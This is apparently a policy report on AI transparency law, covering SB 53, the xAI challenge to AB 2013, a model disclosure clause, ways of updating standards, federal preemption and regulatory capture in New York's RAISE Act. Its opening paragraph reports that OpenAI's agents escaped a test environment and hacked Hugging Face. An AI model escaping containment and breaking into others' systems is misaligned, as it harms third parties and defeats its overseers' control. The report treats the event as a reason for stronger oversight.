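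California did sue OpenAI on November 16, but over a different event. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit alleges a public nuisance and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

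Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and said it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident. No court has ruled on the claims.

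The complaint also shows how hard it can be to get evidence. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the allegation is right, even an official with subpoena power struggled to find out what had happened inside the company. An open requirement therefore needs to make companies keep specific records, such as who approved a release and on what evidence, and hand them over by a deadline.

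### Fair notice and compelled speech

The US Constitution limits how open a disclosure requirement can be. Under the principle of fair notice, a law must make its requirements reasonably clear before the government can punish anyone for breaking them. The commitments that companies write for themselves under SB 53 are likely to meet this standard, since a company would struggle to argue that it had no notice of them. Phrases such as "widely accepted" and "state of the art" would be more open to challenge in an American statute with heavy daily fines, although courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules than in criminal ones.

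The First Amendment imposes a separate limit. A government that makes a company publish information is compelling it to speak, and courts apply one of three tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
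- ***Central Hudson*** review, named after a Supreme Court case, covers commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- ***Zauderer*** review, named after another case, is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, and most laws survive it.

The first big test for AI is a challenge to California's AB 2013, a training data law that took effect on the same day as SB 53. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used, covering twelve listed topics such as who owns the data, roughly how many data points it contains, whether any is copyrighted and whether it includes personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on December 29, 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency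 (AB 2013)* (2026). In January, xAI asked the court to block the law, arguing that the law was too vague and forced the company to give up valuable trade secrets without compensation, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports.

A list of twelve topics is more specific than anything in SB 53's framework requirement, but xAI still challenged the statute with the list on several points. The statute doesn't define "dataset" or "data point". It refers to "training" data in one place and data used in "development" in another. The summary must include the twelve topics but is "not limited to" them, so xAI said it could never know whether it had disclosed enough. xAI also asked whether the law covered systems that a company licenses from someone else.

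Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length. He accepted that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity" on its own, but pointed out that a precise list followed it. He also noted that xAI used the word "dataset" easily throughout its own complaint. He reasoned that a list can be non-exhaustive without being vague, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has upheld laws that list no factors at all. He left the difference between "training" and "development" for later in the case.

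On compelled speech, Bernal found that the disclosures were probably commercial, since they help people choose between AI models. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, though not a likelihood. He decided only that xAI hadn't met the demanding standard for emergency relief. The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that he did not endorse the law's constitutionality.

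xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where California argued that AB 2013 regulates "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). At the hearing on November 18 the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains in effect meanwhile. A win for California on appeal would leave the main case unresolved.

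SB 53's risk summaries are probably more vulnerable to a court challenge than AB 2013's list, because a summary of catastrophic risk is partly opinion and the state wrote the definition of "catastrophic". The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law requiring online services to report on their products' risks to children, because it made businesses "opine" on harmful content. In a climate case, the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy but temporarily blocked mandatory reporting on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

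The open wording that makes SB 53 hard to enforce may also make it easier to defend in court. In a 2024 case about social media, a Ninth Circuit panel suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies, and a safety framework is largely a company's description, in its own words, of the policies it already has.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, and to tie disclosures to the product and how companies develop or use it. For example, a law could ask for a model's test score and the score that would have stopped its release. Asking how dangerous the model is makes a constitutional challenge and a vague answer more likely.

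### A clause with the gaps closed

The following draft keeps the choice of tests open but gives an enforcer something to check. The legislature would fill in the brackets.

> (1) For each frontier model it deploys, a large frontier developer shall publish the dangers it tested for, the method and result of each test, and the result that would have stopped deployment. (2) The developer shall list each practice in [named document, edition and date] that it did not follow, state what it did instead, and publish any test results comparing the two. (3) A developer may satisfy clause 2 by stating truthfully that it followed every practice in that document. (4) If the agency notifies a developer that a report omits information needed to understand a listed item, the developer shall add it within 30 days. No penalty applies to that omission before the deadline. (5) The agency shall date its guidance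 and keep old versions public. The version in force when a developer publishes a report applies to that report. (6) A court shall read an ambiguous commitment in a safety framework against the developer that wrote it.

The first paragraph is a minimum list. AB 2013 also has one, which helped it withstand xAI's vagueness argument. Drafters should define the list's terms and use the same word for the same thing throughout, because xAI exploited inconsistencies in AB 2013's wording.

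A clear list can also miss the event that matters. SB 53 makes developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but only those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running when its models attacked Hugging Face, KQED reports. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* reports that Wiener has since called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). For transparency reports, the agency can fill some of these gaps by requesting missing information. The 30-day deadline gives companies fair notice, so they aren't fined for failing to guess what else the agency wanted. Incident reports need a similar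 open-ended entry, but with a much shorter deadline.

The duty to explain departures means that a company cannot ignore best practice without giving a reason. British listed companies have long worked under a similar "comply or explain" rule for corporate governance. Its known weakness is that companies can give stock explanations, such as that their circumstances are different. The draft therefore asks what the developer did instead and for any test results. A developer with no comparative results to publish would have to leave that part blank, and readers could see that. Because these questions are mostly factual, they also carry less First Amendment risk than an order to justify a safety philosophy.

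Naming a reference document settles the argument over whether consensus exists. The document could be a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology or part of the EU Code, but the clause should give the edition and date. A reference to "the latest version" would let whoever edits the document change the law. If the clause names one edition, however, somebody must update the reference before it becomes outdated.

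The third paragraph is a safe harbour, which treats a company as compliant if it follows a specified course. It gives cautious developers the certainty that a general standard lacks and a reason to adopt the named practices in full. SB 53's acceptance of system cards is a weak version of this. A safe harbour that covers too much is dangerous, so the one in the draft excuses a company only from explaining departures. The company must still publish its test results, and following an approved document would be no defence if a model caused harm. The legislature should also set an expiry date, or companies will have a reason to defend an outdated document that protects them.

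Putting a date on guidance prevents the kind of dispute that a regulator lost at the Supreme Court in 2012. The Federal Communications Commission had found Fox and ABC in breach of its indecency rules for brief swearing and nudity, under a stricter policy that it announced only after the broadcasts. The Court threw out the findings because the broadcasters had lacked fair notice. An AI agency would risk the same result if it tightened its reading of "material" or "state of the art" and applied the new reading to last year's reports. Fixing the date barely limits the agency, which can still revise its guidance as often as the science requires and apply each revision to the next report.

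## Choosing who may change the standard, and how quickly

An agency can revise its guidance as often as the science requires only if a legislature has given it that job, and California's legislature has not done so. Other laws and bills give the power to change a disclosure requirement to a state or federal official, a standards committee, a drafting group convened by a regulator, or the companies themselves. Some of these can act in weeks, but others need years.

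### A test item: AI doing AI research

One way to compare them is to ask how soon each could deliver a single new disclosure item. In October 2026, for example, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). The worry is that capabilities could jump between scheduled reports once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors.

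ARI had set out a version of the idea in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), under which the largest developers would file confidential reports with the federal government every quarter. The reports would use metrics that an auditor could check, and would describe how much human oversight remained. Developers would report material changes within four business days, and the government would publish an aggregate report once a year. ARI chose the short cycle because it thinks automated research is the capability most likely to advance too fast for any fixed schedule for reviewing standards.

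No American statute explicitly requires developers to disclose how much of their research AI does. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a developer could write one without including this information. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), regulators would also need metrics for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and these don't yet exist. The first disclosures would have to use things a company can count, such as the share of code changes that no person reviewed, with a paragraph on what the count misses.

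### Legislatures acting on advice

California's Department of Technology must make its first annual recommendations by January 1, 2027. It advises only on how to define a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determines who is covered. It doesn't recommend new disclosure items, so a legislator would have to introduce a bill on automated research without waiting for the department.

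A California bill introduced in January normally passes by mid-September if it passes at all. The governor then has about a month to sign it, and it takes effect the following January 1. A bill with an urgency clause takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. The process can be fast when legislators want something. Wiener added the transparency duties to SB 53, an existing bill, in July 2025, and they were in force less than six months later.

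The department's advice will usually take longer. If the Legislature adopts the January 2027 recommendations without an urgency clause, they become law in January 2028, on the day the next year's set is due. Future of Privacy Forum credits the arrangement with "definitional adaptability", which seems generous because the department can only recommend changes. A stronger version would bring each recommendation into force after six months unless the Legislature passed a bill rejecting it. That would be close to the rulemaking power that legislators removed from SB 53, but with a delay.

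The advantage of this route is that a legislature can add any item the constitution allows, whereas anyone else can add only what is authorized by an existing legal text.

### Agencies with rulemaking power

A US agency that wants to add a disclosure item publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule. The White House may spend up to three months reviewing an important rule before publication, and a rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after it. A contested rule commonly takes more than a year. An agency can skip the comment stage if it has "good cause", but courts read that exception narrowly.

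The agency also needs clear statutory language to rely on. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a phrase that might have let an agency add a disclosure item in 2020 may no longer be enough.

The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act from January 1, 2027, after at least 60 days of public comment. It is the only U.S. agency that could address automated research next year without a new statute. Its clearest power is over the disclosure statement, but a developer would argue that legislators meant the office to request more business details there, not research metrics.

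The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, criteria for "substantial" and "material" changes, and rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs. The IVOs would settle some of the remaining detail through their own testing methods. The Under Secretary would review the framework requirements at least once a year.

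The Under Secretary's power to add automated research varies by document. The framework rules must cover nine topics "at a minimum", so the Under Secretary could add a tenth. The transparency report is less flexible. Its eleven headings are set in the statute, and the Under Secretary may prescribe only "approaches, formats, and procedures" for it, which a new category of information is hard to describe as. For incident reports, the same bill lets the Under Secretary require any additional information by regulation. Copying that line into the section on transparency reports would make clear that the Under Secretary can add automated research there too.

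The 180-day deadline for the regulations and reporting mechanisms looks optimistic. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an online critique, points out that the Act creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions section. Developers' registration fees can cover only the cost of running the register. Developers must also publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, whether or not the rules are ready. If the rules were more than six months late, the first frameworks would appear before any minimum requirements were in place, and companies would have a year's head start in setting the norm.

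Under the bill, each coverage threshold should capture the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. That is hard to do when the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds. Any change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. King criticized the raise-only rule and also found a gap in the top tier, which requires a developer to exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold. A research company with no revenue could spend far more than $10 billion and avoid the IVO assessment. Only Congress could fix that, since the Under Secretary could not lower the revenue threshold.

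ARI's blueprint, by contrast, would let the regulator add risk domains but never remove one, and each revision of the safety standards would have to protect the public at least as well as the last. This would stop an unsympathetic administration from weakening the standards. But somebody has to judge whether a new method protects people as well as the old one. When nobody can measure that, the safest course for an official is to keep the old requirement and add the new one.

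**H.R. 8094.** The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the FTC a year to write disclosure rules, which would apply 90 days later. The bill lists eight kinds of information that the rules must include, and the FTC could raise or lower the coverage thresholds.

For most items, this divides the work better than the FRONTIER Act does, because the FTC could add to the list as well as format it. But any addition would have to improve the transparency of a model's training data, documentation, testing or operations, and how a company runs its research department doesn't fit easily into any of these. The FTC might cover it by treating a company's internal use of a model as part of the model's "operations", but a developer would have a respectable argument against that reading.

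### Standards bodies

Standards bodies write the methods that laws refer to. They are good at agreeing on shared terms and rules for counting, which the automation item badly needs, but they cannot require anyone to report.

The nearest American candidate is CAISI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorized it, so an administration could rename or close it on its own. The House Science Committee's substitute text for another bill, H.R. 9363, would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of enactment. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and wants CAISI to write guidelines on managing the risks of rapid improvement in AI.

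NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework two years after Congress asked for it in January 2021. A supplement on generative AI took only about nine months, from October 2023 to July 2024, because a presidential order set a deadline. NIST can evidently work quickly when given a short deadline, at least on voluntary guidance.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is slower. It allows projects up to three years and reviews finished standards every five years. National members vote on the text, which gives the result wide acceptance. ISO's standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and covers how organizations should run a risk process, guidance that stays useful over time. A standard for measuring automated research that took three years to write would probably describe practices that no developer still used.

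Late standards helped delay part of the EU's AI Act. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software for hiring. The work was due in April 2025 and ran late. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted a faster procedure aimed at finishing by late 2026. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the legal duties, partly because companies had no standards to follow. SoylentNews, a technology news site, reports that the deadlines are now December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, and it blames industry pressure for the delay.

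Frontier models fall under other parts of the act, so this delay didn't affect them. But an American legislature that required developers to report "in accordance with standards issued by CAISI" would run the same risk. A safer law would start the reporting duty on a fixed date with a simple default form, then replace the form once the standard is issued.

### A code that companies help to draft

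The EU is using a code of practice for frontier models until standards exist. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting and invited developers, academics and civil society groups to comment. About a thousand participants took part. Work began in September 2024. The chairs published three drafts by March 2025 and the final Code on July 10, ten weeks after the legal deadline. The Commission and the member states endorsed it on August 1, the day before developers' duties took effect.

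Ten months is quick for a document with that many readers. Most leading developers also signed it, and an agency rule might not have won that support. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

The Code combines a fixed requirement with an open one. Its transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form with set fields, including release dates, architecture, training data, computing power and energy use. The form marks which fields go to regulators and which go to companies that build on the model. Adding a field requires a revision. The safety chapter, which applies to the few developers of the most capable models, relies on the open "state of the art" standard.

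The safety chapter nearly covers the automation item already. It includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers must consider when they identify systemic risks, so a signatory should examine whether its model could do this work. But that examination would not tell the regulator how much of the work the model is doing, which would show whether people still control the process.

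The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of the Code but sets no date. The Commission has indicated a review at least every two years, so the first should come by the summer of 2027. If the revision took as long as the original, the new text would arrive around June 2028. The Commission can amend the act's own annex on technical documentation more quickly, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. That documentation goes to regulators who request it, and the public wouldn't see it.

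Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties had begun a year earlier, without the risk of a fine, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. Because signing the Code is voluntary, a company that dislikes a new field can decline the revised version, though it would lose some convenience and possibly some goodwill.

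### Developers changing their own disclosures

Companies can change the standard by far the fastest. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in one week of September 2026, two leading labs each disclosed that AI was increasingly building its own next version. No regulator had to propose or finalize a rule first.

The disclosures also show why speed isn't enough. OpenAI says that AI agents can now do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening. Both statements are useful, but neither gives the share of research that AI does. A lab could also switch to a different measure next year without telling readers how it relates to the old one.

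A law could require any developer that publishes such a figure voluntarily to keep publishing it or explain why it stopped. But this might discourage developers from publishing the figure at all. Some of the listed companies that Bourveau and colleagues interviewed already feared such a commitment, even without a law requiring it. If legislators want the figure published regularly, they should require it from all developers.

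### What US law lets private bodies decide

Several of these routes let private parties write requirements, and the US Constitution limits how binding those requirements can be. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it accepted a scheme in which producers proposed prices, because a government commission made the final decision to approve or change them.

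Courts still apply that test. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a law under which a private authority wrote safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could check the rules against the statute but couldn't change them. Congress then gave the FTC that power, and later rulings accepted the rulemaking arrangement. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund whose private administrator helps calculate the charge, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision.

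A statute that bound every developer to whatever the leading developers agreed was best practice would look uncomfortably like the coal law, with some companies writing rules for their competitors. SB 53 avoids this problem because each company binds only itself. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led, industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices stockbrokers. That model can survive a court challenge mainly because the SEC supervises the body and generally has to approve its rules. An AI version would need an agency in the same position, with enough staff to review the rules properly, so the government would still have to build expertise.

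Federal agencies face a related limit when they adopt private standards, because they have to incorporate a specific edition. If a standard changes every year, the agency needs a new rule every year to keep up, and drafters should budget for that work.

### Preemption and the loss of a second route

So far, every binding disclosure law for frontier AI in the United States has come from a state. As long as states can act, a slow federal official is only an inconvenience, because California or New York can require a disclosure that the federal standard lacks. If a federal law bars states from regulating the subject, updates to the standard depend on the federal procedure. A bill's preemption and rulemaking clauses should therefore be considered together, although Congress has mostly argued about preemption.

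In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 was narrower and would have displaced, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. More than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the clause and warned that it would hamstring them while AI was advancing quickly, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

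The July bill narrowed the subject again, to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It also dropped the expiry date, which deserves more attention than it has received. A poor federal list would have been the only one in force for three years under the June draft, but under the July bill it would remain the only one until Congress acted again.

| | June draft | July bill | November rework, as reported |
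|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate model development | "New substantive obligations" on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Only those less stringent than the federal law |
| Expiry | After three years | None | Not reported |
| Who updates the details | Commerce, by rule; CAISI advises on definitions every year from 2028 | The Under Secretary, by rule | Not reported |
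| Money for the updater | $100 million a year for CAISI, 2027 to 2029 | Registration fees, for the register only | Not reported |
| Disclosure of automated research | Not named | Not named | Required, with audits |

The word "new" in the July bill is ambiguous. King reads the clause as covering new state laws, which would leave SB 53 unaffected. The Office of Representative Trahan says the clause is aimed at statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act, all of which will predate any federal law. On that reading, "new" presumably means additional to what federal law requires. The text allows either reading, and a company facing a California penalty would certainly argue for the second. Under both, a state could not add the automation item once the bill became law, if the item related to catastrophic risk. The bill covers disclosure to "any State, member of the public, or other person",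 so a state could not require even a confidential filing with a state agency.

Trahan's reported rework would change this by letting stricter state laws survive. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to Politico's account, which Lau and colleagues cite. ARI's blueprint treats states in much the same way, since compliance with the federal rules would satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement. This approach keeps the second route open, but someone has to decide which rule is stricter. If federal law requires an audited report every year and a state requires an unaudited one every quarter, the answer isn't obvious. A drafter should specify who decides and have them compare the laws item by item, because comparing whole statutes would let one strong federal provision displace an unrelated state one.

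Time has nearly run out for the bill in its present form. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said the pieces of the original package could be combined for a December floor vote. Bills that haven't passed die when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses, and Axios suggested in June that Democrats would probably prefer their own framework if they won both. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a special committee on automated research, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel on AI because they want their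 own committees to keep handling the subject. Democrats will also have only 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes.

### When each route would deliver

The dates below are rough estimates for someone who starts work on the automation item in December 2026. For the two federal bills, they assume that Congress passes a law by July 1, 2027, which would be quick. They also assume that agencies meet their deadlines, that CAISI takes as long as NIST took to produce its generative AI supplement, and that the EU begins its review in August 2027.

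The comparison depends on how often developers release new models. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, had GPT-5.6 ready by June, and released its Astra models by September, or about one new model every three and a half months. This is a small sample from one company in one year, and other developers' intervals will differ.

| Route | Estimated date | OpenAI releases by then | Would it bind? |
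|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | Already under way | 0 | Only if the company writes it into its safety framework |
| CAISI guidance | September 2027 | 2 or 3 | No |
| New York rule | October 2027 | 3 | Yes, if the office's power reaches that far |
| California statute | January 2028 | 4 | Yes |
| Revised EU Code | June 2028 | 5 | Indirectly, for companies that sign |
| FRONTIER Act framework rule | July 2028 | 5 | Yes |
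| H.R. 8094 rule | October 2028 | 6 | Yes, if the FTC's power reaches that far |
| ISO standard | Early 2030 | 11 | Not until a law adopts it |

The federal estimates include the time needed to pass the law, so they overstate how slow an agency would be once it existed. An established office with clear authority could probably add an item to the list in about a year, which is no faster than California's Legislature at its normal pace. The agency's advantage is that it must review the list every year, while a legislature can go a decade without doing so.

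No binding route keeps up with model releases, and somewhat faster rulemaking wouldn't change that. Reducing the number of things that need a rule would help more. A statute could name automated research as a subject now and require a filing every quarter, so the duty wouldn't depend on a release. The agency would set the metrics by rule and review them yearly, using CAISI's guidance on how to count. Between rules, it could request missing information about a listed subject under a power like the one in the draft clause above. The first figures might then reach an official within weeks of the law taking effect, although they would be confidential and rather untidy.

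The standard can also change too often. Developers need time to build systems that collect a new metric, and if the metrics changed every quarter, nobody could tell whether automation had increased or the definition had changed. Changing the metrics at most once a year, and having developers report the old and new versions side by side for the first year, would avoid most of these problems.

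## Limiting companies' power over their own standard

Whoever updates a disclosure standard needs to learn what good practice is, and most of the people who can tell them work for the companies that have to follow the standard. A law based on "consensus best practice" gives those companies even more influence, because their own conduct becomes evidence of what the law requires.

Suppose only five companies train frontier models, and a practice counts as best practice once most of them follow it. If three let outsiders test each model before release, an official can require the other two to do the same. But if one of the three stops before the official acts, the official can't require outside testing of anyone, even though the evidence that it works hasn't changed. One company can therefore block the requirement without lobbying anyone. Leading developers do change their commitments. In February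 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to delay research it considered potentially dangerous if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026).

### What counts as capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. When a few companies gain a lot from a decision and everyone else loses a little, the companies have a reason to organize and the public mostly doesn't (Engstrom 2013). Disclosure by frontier developers fits this pattern well, because a handful of companies would bear the burden of a new reporting duty, while the benefit would go to millions of people who might never hear of it.

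Stigler also thought that researchers could infer a law's real purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that shortcut, because every regulation benefits somebody and a search for winners will always find some. They ask anyone alleging capture to show three things:

1. a public interest, defined clearly enough that evidence could prove the definition wrong;
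2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new railroad commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' point of view. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected capture.

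Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation worse, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new one. They suspect the weak form is fairly common, so evidence of capture is usually a reason to repair a law rather than repeal it.

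Open standards make regulatory capture harder to detect. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statute itself as a measure of the public interest, so that capture appears as a gap between the law's intent and the regulator's actions. If a statute requires developers to publish test results and an agency stops asking for them, anyone can see the gap. But if the statute requires whatever the industry agrees on, the industry can lower the requirement without creating a gap.

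The agreement itself may also be partly the industry's work. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (2023), a study of digital trade negotiations, describes how lobbyists built on ideas that officials already held, until the officials wrote the industry's framing into law as the public interest. The study calls this capture "through a veneer of consensus". It covers only one policy field, but lobbying could work the same way in AI, where companies and safety officials already share much of their vocabulary.

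### The channels that experts named

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for these channels in US AI policy. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with European or British think tanks. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each interviewee a table of possible channels and asked which mattered most.

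| Channel | Interviews naming it, of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies' own policies become the starting point for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money and computing power steer research |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold some facts and promote others |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives and to people who build models |
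| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored content and co-host events |

Agenda-setting is the channel of influence closest to a best-practice standard. Interviewees said Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments shaped what regulators then considered. One expert at a technical research organization called industry consensus by far the biggest channel, since governments often defer to it. Trade associations can create the impression of consensus, and two European interviewees thought the largest members have more control over what an association says.

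Companies also have an information advantage over government. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly describes officials who know they lack expertise and turn to the dominant companies for it. Independent experts could correct this, but many depend on the same companies for research funding or computing power. One interviewee recalled asking a group of people at an AI ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, about their ties to Google DeepMind and learning that a large percentage had been affiliated with it at some point.

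The counts measure how many experts recognized a channel, not how much it changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and all the interviews took place before any American frontier AI law was in force. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy, though many worried about the level of industry influence. No one thought companies were then seeking capture through the design of regulatory institutions. That view is probably out of date, because Hassabis has since proposed an industry-funded standards body and Congress is considering private verifiers.

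Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Only three discussed what the pair call entry-barrier capture, in which companies use regulation against competitors. People have made both of these opposite accusations about frontier AI laws.

### How New York's audit requirement disappeared

New York's RAISE Act is the obvious test of the accusation that companies weaken rules. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says New York passed an audit requirement that was then "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) gives a different sequence. The bill as introduced required large developers to hire outside auditors, who would report to the attorney general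 every year. Legislators removed that requirement, along with whistleblower protections, in an amendment before the governor's rewrite. MultiState's account is more detailed, and it puts the removal of the audit requirement before the best-documented lobbying began.

That lobbying focused on Governor Hochul. A New York governor can sign a bill on the condition that legislators pass a second bill amending it, and Hochul has done so with about one bill in seven, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025). Industry groups including NetChoice had failed to stop the RAISE Act in the legislature, so they pressed her to reject it, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports. The American Innovators Network spent more than $100,000 on digital ads, and a super PAC with over $100 million from the venture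 capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president and others joined the campaign, according to San Francisco Public Press (2026).

In December 2025 Hochul sent back a draft that crossed out the whole act and replaced it with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators won back some of their provisions.

| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, 2026 |
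|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | None | None |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Allowed |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable in itself | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Oversight | Attorney general | New office that can make rules; attorney general enforces |

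For most of these changes, the June text is a fair measure of the public interest, because elected legislators had passed it and 73 of the 79 letters they received supported it. The bill then clearly shifted towards what industry wanted. Industry's intent and actions are easy to document, but it is harder to show that they caused the shift. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports, from unnamed sources, that Hochul's draft went beyond what the industry group Tech:NYC was seeking, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Hochul may also have wanted New York and California to have the same standard at a time when President Trump was planning an executive order against state AI laws.

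Supporters and opponents of the bill both raised money for her. Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC held fundraisers for her, according to The American Prospect. San Francisco Public Press mentions a fundraiser co-hosted by the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, that brought in nearly $250,000.

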